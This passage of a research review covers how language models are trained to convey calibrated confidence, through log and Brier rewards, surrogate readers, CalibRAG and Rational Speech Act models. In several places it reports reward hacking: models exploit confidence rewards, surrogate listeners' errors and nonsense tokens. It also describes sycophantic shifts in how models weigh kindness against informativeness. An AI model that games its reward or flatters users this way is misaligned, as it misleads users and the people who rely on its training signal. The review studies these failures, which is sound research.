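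However, the graded reward is more sensitive to a listener's errors. If a simulated listener gives 0.99 to a wrong answer where a person would have given 0.95, the log reward drops from −3.0 to −4.6, while a threshold would treat both the same. The *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is also proper and limits the effect of such errors. Used as a penalty, it averages 0.210 at an induced confidence of 0.70, 0.273 at 0.95 and 0.294 at 0.99.

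Rewarding correctness alone would not produce calibrated forecasts. *SanSi* (2026) trains a model to choose between fixed options. The paper explains that a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one is highest on average when the model puts all its probability on one option. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) says that such rewards treat a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so they can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves.

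The 70% in the table is the speaker's success rate across many questions about which it is equally unsure. Each question has only one true answer, so the best forecast for "Who was Australia's first prime minister?" gives Edmund Barton 100%. But the speaker can't tell which of its answers are wrong, so the best it can do is induce a confidence of 0.70 on all of them. Its reward rises further if it learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, or learns more of the answers. The log reward therefore encourages accuracy as well as calibration.

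### Naming the alternatives

LACIE ranks an unconvincing wrong answer as highly as a convincing right one. The log reward doesn't, because it depends on how much probability the reader gives the true answer, so doubt about a wrong answer is useful only if it leads the reader to consider the right one.

One of the paper's examples concerns Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the gun silencer. A model trained only for factual accuracy wrote that he had invented the Maxim machine gun. A reader who believed this would give the silencer no probability. The researchers treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which makes the reward −9.21. The linguistically calibrated model gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and "the machine gun" another 25%. The answer it rated most likely was also wrong, but if a reader adopted its percentages, the reward would be −1.39.

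*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related loophole in training on stated confidence. If a model earns a bonus for being right and a log penalty for misstating its confidence, it may score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence. The Brier score prevents this because its penalty is bounded. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets. Band and colleagues' reward gives no credit for a deliberately wrong, low-confidence answer, because such an answer still doesn't name the true one.

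But their reward also has a weakness when the speaker can think of only one candidate answer. Suppose that candidate has a 70% chance of being right. Whenever it is wrong, the speaker hasn't named the true answer, which therefore gets the minimum probability however cautious the wording. Hedging doesn't raise the reward when the candidate is wrong and lowers it when the candidate is right, so the speaker does best to sound certain. The proof that the reward is proper doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the speaker can lead the reader to any forecast, including one that gives the unnamed answers the remaining 30%.

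The trained model seems to have learned to list alternatives. In the published examples where it is unsure of the main answer, the probabilities it gives always add up to 100%, though some of the options look like padding. Asked which classic book has a boy hiding in an apple barrel, it gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and "another book" 5%.

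### Training in three steps

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on questions from TriviaQA. They used Claude 2, a commercial model from Anthropic, to turn each question into a request for a paragraph on the same topic.

The first step teaches the speaker to express confidence at all. For each of 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs from Llama 2 and had Claude merge them into one, with statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If most samples named one band and a few named another, the summary would give the first a high percentage and the second a low one. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 to write such summaries directly. This method assumes that claims are more likely to be true if they recur across samples, so a misconception that appears in all eight becomes a confident statement. Eight samples also give only a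 coarse measure of confidence, since each one changes a claim's frequency by 12.5 percentage points.

The second step builds a listener that takes little compute to run. The researchers gave Claude paragraphs written for 20,000 further questions and instructed it to list the answers each paragraph offered and assign each a probability, ignoring its prior knowledge. They then trained two smaller models to imitate Claude, one to extract the possible answers and the other to assign the probabilities. Together, these models form the *surrogate reader*, $\tilde f$, which assigns zero probability to any answer the first model doesn't extract.

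The last step is reinforcement learning on another 40,000 questions, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The surrogate reader's forecast for each new paragraph supplies the reward. The quantity to maximise, averaged over questions and paragraphs, is

$$\log\tilde f(x,z)_y-\lambda\Bigl|1-\sum_{y'}\tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|-\beta\log\frac{\pi(z\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(z\mid q)}$$

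Here $\pi$ is the speaker during this step and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the speaker at the end of the first step. The researchers also add a constant of 5, which they found made the speaker less likely to exploit the reward.

The middle term is the *normalisation penalty*. The surrogate reader judges each answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. Without the penalty, a paragraph that led it to give both A and B a probability of 1 would get a perfect log reward of 0, whichever was true. With $\lambda=5$, the value used in training, that paragraph's reward falls to −5, while an honest 70–30 forecast averages −0.61. Band and colleagues prove that any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the reward strictly proper again, so only the true probabilities maximise it. If the probabilities add up to $Z > 1$, inflating them can raise the expected log reward by at most $\log Z$, which is always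 less than the penalty of $\lambda(Z-1)$.

The final term is a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It discourages paragraphs that the speaker would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning. With $\beta=0.1$, a paragraph that training has made 22,000 times as likely loses about one point. The surrogate reader was trained on paragraphs from the earlier speaker, so it may misjudge very different text, and without the penalty the speaker could exploit those errors.

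### Results with simulated readers

The researchers mainly compare against a Llama 2 7B model trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions, with a reward for correct answers. Claude served as the reader for four sets of questions. TriviaQA and Jeopardy cover general knowledge, SciQ contains science exam questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions written by experts. The fifth test was to write short biographies of 500 people, and Claude checked each claim against Wikipedia.

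| Test | Trained for factual accuracy (accuracy / ECE) | Summaries only | Summaries and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% / 0.367 | 61.0% / 0.166 | 64.7% / 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% / 0.359 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 65.7% / 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% / 0.439 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 56.9% / 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% / 0.620 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 38.9% / 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% / 0.601 | 44.5% / 0.301 | 46.8% / 0.266 |

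The full method has much lower ECE than training for factual accuracy. Its accuracy is similar or slightly higher on the four sets of questions and about seven points higher on the biographies. But the ECE figures in the first column are just 1 minus accuracy. The factual model doesn't express confidence, so the researchers assumed that readers would believe everything it wrote and set its confidence to 1. Almost any sensible hedging would lower its ECE.

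Band and colleagues defend the assumption by reporting a correlation of 0.993 between a fixed confidence of 1 and the confidence people inferred from the factual model's text. An ordinary correlation with a constant is undefined, so it is unclear what this number measures. The people were also told to interpret the text literally and set aside what they knew. For a sceptical reader who assigned 63% confidence to every plain answer on TriviaQA, the factual model's ECE would be about zero.

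The comparison between the second and third columns avoids this problem, because both models express confidence. Reinforcement learning cut the remaining ECE by 35% on TriviaQA, 46% on Jeopardy and 32% on SciQ, but by only 12% on BioASQ and the biographies. It also raised accuracy by nearly four points on TriviaQA. So rewarding the reader's forecasts helps, but it helps less on material far from the training questions.

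Calibration also gets worse on that material. On BioASQ, the fully trained model was right 39% of the time, with an ECE of 0.342. If all of the miscalibration was overconfidence, the reader gave an average probability of 73% to the answers it rated most likely. The model had learned to express uncertainty about trivia, but its biomedical answers still conveyed far too much confidence.

To check what reinforcement learning adds to sampling, the researchers had Claude read fresh summaries of eight Llama 2 paragraphs. The summaries had an ECE of 0.112 on TriviaQA, about the same as the fully trained model, which wrote only one paragraph. On SciQ their ECE was worse, at 0.295 compared with the trained model's 0.213. The trained model therefore did more than reproduce the frequencies in its own samples.

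GPT-4, given eight example summaries in its prompt but no additional training, had an ECE of 0.119 on TriviaQA, 0.130 on Jeopardy, 0.225 on SciQ and 0.281 on BioASQ. Its accuracy was 61–80%, far above Llama 2's. The trained Llama 2 was better calibrated on Jeopardy, GPT-4 was better on BioASQ, and the two were close on TriviaQA and SciQ. Linguistic calibration thus made Llama 2 about as well calibrated as a much stronger model, but the experiments don't show how much it would improve GPT-4.

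The biography task tests claims that the reward never directly covered. Each training request had only one question attached, so the speaker could earn a good reward for a paragraph with one well-judged claim and several careless ones. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he comes from South Africa. Band and colleagues also found that their models made more claims that were imprecise but true, which partly explains the higher accuracy on biographies.

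Claude wrote the summaries, supplied the forecasts that the surrogate reader imitated, helped choose the final version of the speaker and then graded it. The grades could therefore reflect Claude's way of reading, much as LACIE's grades could reflect Mistral-7B's. This risk is probably smaller for explicit percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. A test with human readers on TriviaQA also gave similar results.

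### What calibration guarantees about decisions

Band and colleagues chose calibrated forecasts as the goal because a 2021 result by Zhao and colleagues links them to good decisions. Suppose a doctor incurs a loss of 1 for treating a patient for the wrong condition, 0 for treating the right one, and 0.2 for ordering another test. To minimize expected loss, the doctor should treat only when more than 80% sure. If the model's text leaves the doctor 70% sure and this confidence is calibrated, treating would bring an average loss of 0.3, so ordering the test is better. If the text instead leaves the doctor 95% sure in the same cases, the doctor treats, expecting an average loss of 0.05, but the actual average is 0.3.

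If the forecasts are calibrated, the doctor can act on them as if they were true and do at least as well, on average, as with any other decision rule in the relevant class. The doctor can also work out the average loss in advance, without knowing any of the true answers.

The guarantees require the speaker to be calibrated for this particular doctor, over the questions that the doctor faces. The true answer must also depend only on the question, and not on the request or the model's text. A diagnosis satisfies this if the question identifies the patient, but a prediction that a bank will fail may not, because customers who read it may withdraw their money.

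The kind of calibration also determines which decisions the guarantees cover. Distribution calibration covers every decision problem. Confidence calibration, which ECE measures, covers only those where the user either picks an answer or declines to, and where all wrong answers are equally bad. The doctor above faces such a decision, but a doctor who must weigh a harmless mistake against a fatal one needs to know how probable each condition is, and a low ECE doesn't guarantee that those probabilities are calibrated.

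Even where the guarantees apply, they concern how well someone can use a forecast, and a calibrated forecast may contain very little information. They hold even for a reader like Listener A in the opening section, who gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The log reward favours a speaker whose text separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is a better training goal than calibration alone.

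### Forecasting whether the user will succeed

In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) object that Band and colleagues' method requires fine-tuning three models and relies on PPO, which can be unstable. Their alternative, CalibRAG, leaves the speaker unchanged and trains a separate forecaster to predict whether a user will reach the right answer with the speaker's help. It is designed for *retrieval-augmented generation*, where a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the request. Retrieved documents can make answers more accurate but also more overconfident, because a model tends to rely on a document even when it is irrelevant.

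To build the training data, the researchers retrieved 20 documents for each request and had Llama-3.1-8B write an answer from each one. A surrogate user, also Llama-3.1-8B, read the answer and tried to solve the original question ten times. If it succeeded seven times, the label for that request and document was 0.7. The forecaster learned to predict these labels by minimizing a log loss, which is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true success rate. The forecaster is a small set of weights added to a frozen copy of the speaker, and it predicts the success rate from the request and the document before the speaker writes anything.

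In use, CalibRAG makes a forecast for each of the 20 documents, and the speaker answers from the document with the highest one. The user sees the answer with the forecast beside it. If the highest forecast is below 0.5, the system can rephrase the request and search again.

The table compares CalibRAG with a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The first two datasets contain general questions and the other three contain medical ones, although none of the training data was medical.

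| Dataset | Stated confidence (accuracy / ECE / AUROC) | CalibRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.4% / 0.192 / 0.675 | 42.7% / 0.060 / 0.773 |
| WebQA | 36.0% / 0.193 / 0.694 | 43.8% / 0.057 / 0.773 |
| BioASQ (yes/no) | 53.7% / 0.466 / 0.524 | 70.8% / 0.241 / 0.667 |
| MMLU-Med | 41.4% / 0.339 / 0.535 | 57.2% / 0.063 / 0.689 |
| PubMedQA | 43.6% / 0.387 / 0.503 | 62.2% / 0.225 / 0.666 |

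CalibRAG was better on every measure, partly because it could choose among 20 documents while the other model used only the top search result. When Jang and colleagues also let the other model choose documents by its own stated confidence on WebQA, its accuracy rose to 42.4% and its AUROC to 0.751, close to CalibRAG's, but its ECE was still 0.208. When CalibRAG had to use the top search result, its accuracy was 42.0% and its ECE was 0.078. Most of CalibRAG's lead in both accuracy and calibration on this dataset therefore remains when it can't choose among documents.

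Part of that calibration may be self-fulfilling, because the surrogate user sees the forecast before deciding. In one published example, the forecast was about 21% for a question about the current year in the Jewish calendar. The surrogate user refused to answer and cited the low confidence as a reason. If the grading counts a refusal as wrong, a low forecast can cause the failure it predicts. Jang and colleagues could check this by hiding the forecast from the surrogate user and measuring calibration again.

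The surrogate user is also a crude stand-in for people. To represent different users, the researchers varied its *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and interpreted a high temperature as a greater willingness to explore. But a person who tolerates risk acts on weaker evidence rather than choosing more randomly. Although the gains persisted with two other models as the surrogate user, the experiments involved no human participants.

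CalibRAG puts a number beside the answer without changing the wording, so a reader may see a 21% forecast next to a paragraph that sounds certain. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) changes the wording after the speaker has finished. It samples several answers, takes one from the largest group that agree, and estimates a calibrated confidence for it. It then looks up hedging phrases that express about that much confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. The phrases must mean the same to the reader as they do in the lookup table, so the method depends on the particular reader, as Band and colleagues' definition does.

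## What does the Rational Speech Act model contribute?

Readers interpret "probably" partly by considering what else the writer could have said. If a friend usually says "I think" before a guess, you will assume they know the answer when they leave it out. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses this reasoning in equations. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 argument that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as is needed. In RSA, speakers choose words by predicting what a listener will infer, and listeners interpret those words by considering why the speaker chose them.

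### The equations

The model starts with a *literal listener*, who knows what words mean but doesn't wonder why the speaker picked them. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $u$ an utterance and $P(w)$ the listener's prior belief. The meaning function $m(u,w)$ is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. A *pragmatic speaker* knows the state and chooses words that lead the literal listener towards it. A *pragmatic listener* then works back from the speaker's words to the state using Bayes' rule:

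$$L_0(w\mid u)\propto m(u,w)\,P(w)$$

$$S_1(u\mid w)\propto \exp\bigl\{\alpha\,[\log L_0(w\mid u)-C(u)]\bigr\}$$

$$L_1(w\mid u)\propto S_1(u\mid w)\,P(w)$$

The *rationality* $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. When $\alpha$ is near zero, the speaker chooses almost at random among the true utterances, and when it is large, the speaker nearly always chooses the best one. The *cost* $C(u)$ represents the effort of producing the utterance. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, set it to the logarithm of the utterance's length, so the speaker is equally likely to choose a description twice as long only if it leads the listener to assign twice the probability to the right state. The last two equations can alternate indefinitely, with each new speaker anticipating the listener before it.

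### How a bare answer comes to signal confidence

To apply this to calibration, let the state be how reliable the speaker is on the question. In state H its answers are right 90% of the time, and in state L only 40%. The speaker knows which state it is in, but not whether this particular answer is right. It can give a bare answer in either state, but can add "I'm not sure" only in L. Both states are equally likely beforehand, the rationality parameter is 1, and the utterance cost is zero.

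After a bare answer, the literal listener assigns each state a probability of 0.5, so its induced confidence is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.4=0.65$. After a hedge, the listener is certain of L. The speaker can only give a bare answer in H. In L, the bare answer has a weight of 0.5 and the hedge a weight of 1, so the speaker hedges 67% of the time.

The pragmatic listener knows this, and takes a missing hedge as evidence for H:

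$$L_1(\mathrm{H}\mid\text{bare})=\frac{1\times0.5}{1\times0.5+\tfrac13\times0.5}=0.75$$

This speaker's bare answers induce a confidence of $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.4=0.775$. This is well calibrated, because 77.5% of those answers are right. But when the speaker gives a bare answer in L, the listener still assigns a probability of 0.775 to an answer with a 40% chance of being right. The ECE for this pair is zero, so it would not reveal this overconfidence.

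A speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener hedges more. After a bare answer, that listener assigns L a probability of only 0.25. In L, the speaker therefore gives the bare answer a weight of 0.25 and the hedge a weight of 1, and so hedges 80% of the time. The table pairs three speakers with both listeners.

| Speaker | Hedges in L | Bare answers that are right | Literal listener's confidence | Pragmatic listener's confidence |
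|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 0% | 65.0% | 0.650 | 0.775 |
| Anticipates a literal listener | 67% | 77.5% | 0.650 | 0.775 |
| Anticipates a pragmatic listener | 80% | 81.7% | 0.650 | 0.775 |

The first row resembles many language models, which seldom express doubt unless prompted. A reader who expects a model to hedge when it is unsure will trust such a model too much. This might help explain why Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

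How often the speaker hedges depends on the model's parameters. With a rationality of 3, a speaker who anticipates the literal listener hedges 89% of the time in L. A penalty of 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) on hedging lowers the original figure of 67% to 50%. Real training may impose such a penalty. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes chat models' poor calibration to human feedback data that penalises hedging.

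Speakers and listeners can also misjudge each other's level of reasoning. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated this with a game in which a speaker names an object's colour, shape or both, and a listener picks the matching picture. Speakers who expected a pragmatic listener used 1.09 words on average, compared with 1.24 for those who didn't. The literal listener picked correctly 80.5% of the time with the briefer speaker and 85.5% with the wordier one. The pragmatic listener also did better with the wordier speaker, scoring 85.6% compared with 81.2%, because it had learned the vocabulary imperfectly. The same reasoning favours stating confidence explicitly. "I'm 90% sure" should mean much the same to literal and pragmatic readers, whereas an answer with no stated confidence leaves one kind of reader with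 a confidence of 0.65 and the other with 0.775.

### From equations to training

The speaker equation compares each utterance with every alternative, which is easy with two and impossible with all the paragraphs a language model could write. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, therefore describes a speaker with limited computing power:

$$S_{\mathrm{bps}}(u\mid z^\star,c)\propto S_{\mathrm{base}}(u\mid z^\star,c)\;L_{\mathrm{ToM}}(z^\star\mid u,c)$$

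Here $c$ is the context and $z^\star$ is what the speaker intends to convey. The base speaker narrows the search to plausible utterances. It also plays the role of RSA's cost term, because an utterance it rarely produces is less likely to be chosen. The "theory-of-mind" listener is the speaker's model of how the real listener will interpret an utterance.

When the model answers, it can write several candidates and such a listener can pick one. *Colors in Context* (2017) is an early example in which neural networks describe and identify colours, with RSA reasoning added on top. The paper also blends literal and pragmatic listeners, because people are often unsure how much to read into a remark. Choosing among candidates requires no further training of the speaker, but the listener has to run for every answer and can choose only from the candidates the base speaker generates. If the base speaker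 hedges in 5% of its responses in state L, at least one hedge appears among ten candidates 40% of the time, and among 50 candidates 92% of the time.

Developers could instead train the speaker to imitate the listener's choices, so that it produces such an answer on the first attempt, without the listener. The limits of the search would remain. A perfect imitator of the ten-candidate procedure would hedge only 40% of the time in L, even if the listener always prefers a hedge there.

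Training on the listener's reward can go further than imitation because the speaker keeps writing new responses, and as hedges become more common, it has more of them to learn from. Linguistic calibration works this way. LACIE falls between the two, since its speaker learns from comparisons within a fixed set of responses.

Nguyen shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chat models, has the same structure. Developers first train a reward model $R(u)$ to predict people's ratings. They then adjust the speaker $S_\theta$ to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model $S_0$. If $S_0$ is the base speaker and the listener is proportional to $\exp(R(u)/\beta)$, the training objective becomes

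$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim S_\theta}[R(u)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S_\theta\,\|\,S_0)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S_\theta\,\|\,S_{\mathrm{bps}})+\text{constant}$$

Maximising the left side therefore brings the speaker as close as possible to the bounded pragmatic speaker. Nguyen compares this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. The original model and the reward model together form a slow system that evaluates each utterance before choosing one, and training teaches a fast system to approximate those choices.

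If the reward is the logarithm of the listener's probability for the true state, $1/\beta$ in the equation also acts as RSA's rationality parameter, because the best speaker then chooses utterance $u$ with probability proportional to $S_0(u)\,L(w\mid u)^{1/\beta}$. If the base speaker hedges 5% of the time in L and the listener is the pragmatic one from the example, the trained speaker would hedge 17% of the time with $\beta=1$ and almost always with $\beta=0.1$, the value used in linguistic calibration.

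Nguyen notes that any language model counts as a bounded pragmatic speaker if it serves as its own listener, so calling an RLHF-trained model one tells us little about whether it anticipates its readers. An ordinary reward model predicts people's ratings, not the accuracy of their beliefs, so training can bring the speaker very close to its target and still leave readers misinformed.

Another limitation, which Nguyen raises, is that the reward model scores each utterance only against the intended interpretation. It can therefore give an utterance a low score without showing what a reader would conclude from it. The surrogate reader in linguistic calibration is better in this respect, because it assigns a probability to every answer it finds in the text.

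The framework also helps diagnose failures. A model can fail because the base speaker never proposes a good utterance, the listener model misjudges real listeners, or the search misses a good option. Nguyen describes a test by Zhao and colleagues in which people rank a model's candidates. If people's choices work much better than the model's, the listener model is the problem. Researchers could apply this test to LACIE by asking people to judge the ten responses it samples for each question.

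### Why LACIE borrows only the idea

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took inspiration from RSA but did not use its equations, because an RSA listener chooses from a fixed set of interpretations. Someone would have to list the possible states and specify in which of them each utterance is true. That is feasible for "I'm not sure" in a two-state example, but it is not obvious how to do it for "Pearl Harbor. Duh." or for a made-up memory of a school lesson. LACIE leaves the interpretation to a language model, which can react to any wording.

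The drawback is that nobody can calculate what LACIE's listener ought to believe. In the worked example, the listener's confidence follows from the speaker's known habits and changes when they do. LACIE's listener stays fixed while the speaker trains, so it doesn't adjust when training changes what the speaker's hedges mean. A related problem, semantic drift, had already appeared in earlier work on training speakers and listeners together, including Lazaridou et al. (2020) and Wang et al. (2021).

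### Accurate beliefs or good decisions?

The standard RSA speaker wants the listener to have accurate beliefs. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, compare this with speakers who care about what the listener does. If a friend is about to step into a busy street, a speaker who wants one particular action might shout "Cross after that car passes!" A speaker who wants the friend to choose well might shout "Look both ways!" The three goals are

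$$U_{\text{belief}}=\log P_L(w\mid u),\qquad U_{\text{action}}=\log \pi_L(a^\star\mid u,A),\qquad U_{\text{combined}}=\sum_{a\in A}\pi_L(a\mid u,A)\,R(a,w)$$

where $A$ is the set of available actions, $\pi_L$ is the listener's probability of choosing each one, $R$ is its reward and $a^\star$ is the best of them.

Sumers and colleagues designed a game called *signaling bandits* to separate these goals. Every object has a colour and a shape, each worth some number of points, and the speaker may send one message about the value of one feature. The listener believes the message and picks one of three objects. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) uses language models as speakers in a version with mushrooms. If spots are worth 1 point, "Spots are +2" is false, but it may still lead the listener to pick the best mushroom.

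Sumers and colleagues simulated the three speakers over all 84 possible sets of three objects. The last column shows how well the listener would do if it used the same message for other sets.

| Speaker's goal | True messages | Best object chosen | Points on this set | Points across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | 100% | 49.9% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| One best action | 33% | 77.2% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
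| Good choices overall (combined) | 36% | 74.2% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The truthful speaker often told the listener something irrelevant to the choice at hand. The other two speakers picked relevant features and exaggerated them, which more than doubled the listener's points on the current set but made its later choices slightly worse. These listeners took every message literally, whereas a listener who expected exaggeration would discount it. In a further simulation, the combined speaker became more truthful when it considered a wider range of choices the listener might face. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues trace a long dispute over Grice's maxims of truthfulness and relevance to this difference between improving a listener's beliefs and improving its actions.

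LACIE has the same trade-off, because its single threshold doesn't penalise exaggeration once the listener accepts an answer. That exaggeration would still hurt a reader who needs 95% confidence before acting.

Considering more decisions removes the incentive to exaggerate, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose readers have thresholds $t$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. A reader with threshold $t$ loses $t$ by acting on a wrong answer and $1-t$ by ignoring a right one, which are the losses that make $t$ the sensible threshold. If the answer induces confidence $c$ in everyone, the average loss is

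$$\int_0^c t\,dt=\frac{c^2}{2}\ \text{ if it is wrong,}\qquad \int_c^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-c)^2}{2}\ \text{ if it is right}$$

This is half the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. A speaker who wants all these readers to decide well should therefore lead them to assign the true probability, even though the speaker's goal is defined only by their decisions.

### When the speaker also wants to be kind

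People also choose words to spare feelings. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used an RSA model of polite speech, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2020, to estimate how language models balance such aims. Its speaker maximises

$$U=\omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

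The first term rewards giving the listener accurate beliefs, the second rewards giving the listener pleasing beliefs, and the third rewards giving a particular impression of the speaker's motives. A parameter $\phi$ describes that impression, from 0 for a speaker who seems to want only to be kind to 1 for one who seems to want only to be informative. In the original study, people who wanted to be both honest and kind about a terrible cake tended to call it "not amazing", which conveys the bad news indirectly.

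Murthy and colleagues gave models the same kind of scene, in which a character privately rates someone's cake or poem from one to five stars and the model picks what the character would say from eight phrases. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no explicit reasoning, low reasoning effort and medium reasoning effort, then found the weights that best explained each model's choices. Low effort raised $\phi$ by 0.23 and medium effort by 0.21, so the models came across as more informative when they reasoned.

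When prompted to be an assistant that makes people feel good, all three model families shifted in the same way, and they shifted more than people given a similar goal. Their $\phi$ fell sharply, their weight on appearances rose, and their weight on information fell. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, where a speaker puts more effort into seeming kind than into informing or actually helping. They suggest checking for it in models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

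They also tracked two small open models during preference training, using two datasets and both DPO and PPO. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. The difference between algorithms may look small partly because PPO's reward model was trained on the same two datasets.

The fitted weights summarise a model's choices but don't show that it calculates anything like these utilities. The method also needs a fixed list of phrases. When Murthy and colleagues let models generate their own, the smaller models failed to cover the full range from praise to criticism. LACIE left out the equations because of the same kind of obstacle. Politeness also makes hedges harder to interpret. If a model writes "I might be wrong, but" before correcting a user, the phrase could express uncertainty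 or just tact.

### Do language models already speak this way?

If ordinary training already made models into RSA speakers, there would be less need to train them on a listener. Jian and Siddharth tested whether Llama3-8B-Instruct behaves like an RSA speaker in a game about furniture. If a room contains a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair, a pragmatic listener takes "the red one" to mean the red desk, because a speaker who meant the chair would have said "the chair".

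Across 2,940 such games, each with seven objects, Jian and Siddharth compared the probability the model gave to various descriptions with the probability from RSA. When they used a rule to decide which descriptions were true, the average correlation was 0.30 for the probabilities and 0.74 for their rank order. The second figure partly reflects the model's ability to separate its own descriptions from ones the researchers had built by rule. Among the model's own descriptions, the rank correlations ranged from about −0.25 to 0.50. The model tended to favour full literal descriptions over shorter ones that relied on inference, and Jian and Siddharth found no clear evidence that it was a good pragmatic speaker. Still, a departure from RSA isn't always a fault, since both listeners in Naszádi and colleagues' simulation did better with longer messages.

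Newer models also struggle when they have to work out what a partner needs to know. Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *CRAFT*, tested 15 models, seven of them frontier systems, on a building task. Three copies of a model each see one side of a target block structure and instruct a builder who sees none of it. Each copy has to supply information that the builder needs and the other copies haven't mentioned. Models with stronger reasoning didn't reliably coordinate better, and better individual messages didn't guarantee a better structure. The task has little to do with confidence, but the results suggest that more capable models won't automatically adapt their wording to a listener.

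### Do people reason this way about a machine?

RSA also assumes that listeners consider why a speaker chose particular words, and people may not do this with a machine. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested 114 people who watched the readings of four simulated drones while a voice assistant warned of problems. A briefing before each scene covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. For one group, the assistant announced problems in full and in order, as in "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time. For the other group, an RSA-based planner took the briefing into account and could shorten a warning to "battery low" when it predicted that the listener would know which drone it meant.

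People with the planner caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% in the other group. The gain came mainly from scenes with little briefing, where the figures were 86.0% and 74.5%. With a fuller briefing, the difference was 3.3 points and not statistically significant. After a shortened alert, participants' first click was correct 92.7% of the time, whereas someone relying on the words alone would have been correct 29.0% of the time. Participants also reached a correct reading about half a second sooner after the alert began, because the alert was shorter.

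Participants didn't rely only on inference about the speaker. They could also see which of the four battery readings was low, and someone asking a chatbot an unfamiliar question has no such check. Prior knowledge did play a part, since people were more likely to click first on a reading they had expected to fail, even after allowing for the number on the screen. The planner also chose different problems to mention and mentioned them at different times, so Das and colleagues can't attribute the gain to shorter alerts alone.

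The group that acted better did not have more accurate beliefs. When participants reported after each scene which readings had become critical, the two groups made about equally large errors overall, which a study that measured only clicks would have missed. Participants may have forgotten problems once they had dealt with them, or never fully understood the situation.

Whether people make such inferences also depends on who they think is speaking. In a 2024 experiment by Mayn and colleagues, cited by Das and colleagues, people interpreted an ambiguous message less pragmatically when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than an adult, although they rated ChatGPT as highly capable. Such readers might infer nothing from a missing hedge and behave more like the literal listener in the example. Cooperation was easier in the drone study because participants were told that the assistant was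 there to help and had received the same briefing. The planner therefore had information about what its listeners had read, which a language model lacks when it answers a stranger.

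## Which listener should the model be trained against?

Asking people to react to every answer a speaker writes during training would take too long and cost too much. Researchers therefore train the speaker against a substitute listener, usually another model, and hope that its wording will affect people in the same way. The speaker can earn its reward by informing this listener, but also by finding phrases that the listener interprets differently from everyone else, a problem known as *semantic drift*.

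### How a speaker exploits its listener

The early evidence comes from communication games in which small neural networks describe pictures. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021), a speaker described one of three images of coloured shapes so that a listener could pick it out. The listener had learned from correct descriptions such as "red circle" and stayed fixed while the speaker trained. The speaker's reward was the log probability the listener assigned to the right image. The researchers then tested the speaker with new listeners that had learned the same language from other examples.

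With a vocabulary of 15 words, the speaker's accuracy on new games was 90% with its training listener and 80% with the new listeners. When it could use all 51,000 word pieces in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, its accuracy was 94% with the training listener but 36% with the new listeners, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only about 1% of the word pieces it used came from the ordinary descriptions of shapes and colours.

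This happened because the listener was overconfident. Its training examples contained almost none of these word pieces, but it still picked an image with near certainty when the speaker used them. The speaker could therefore find nonsense that happened to make the listener pick the right image.

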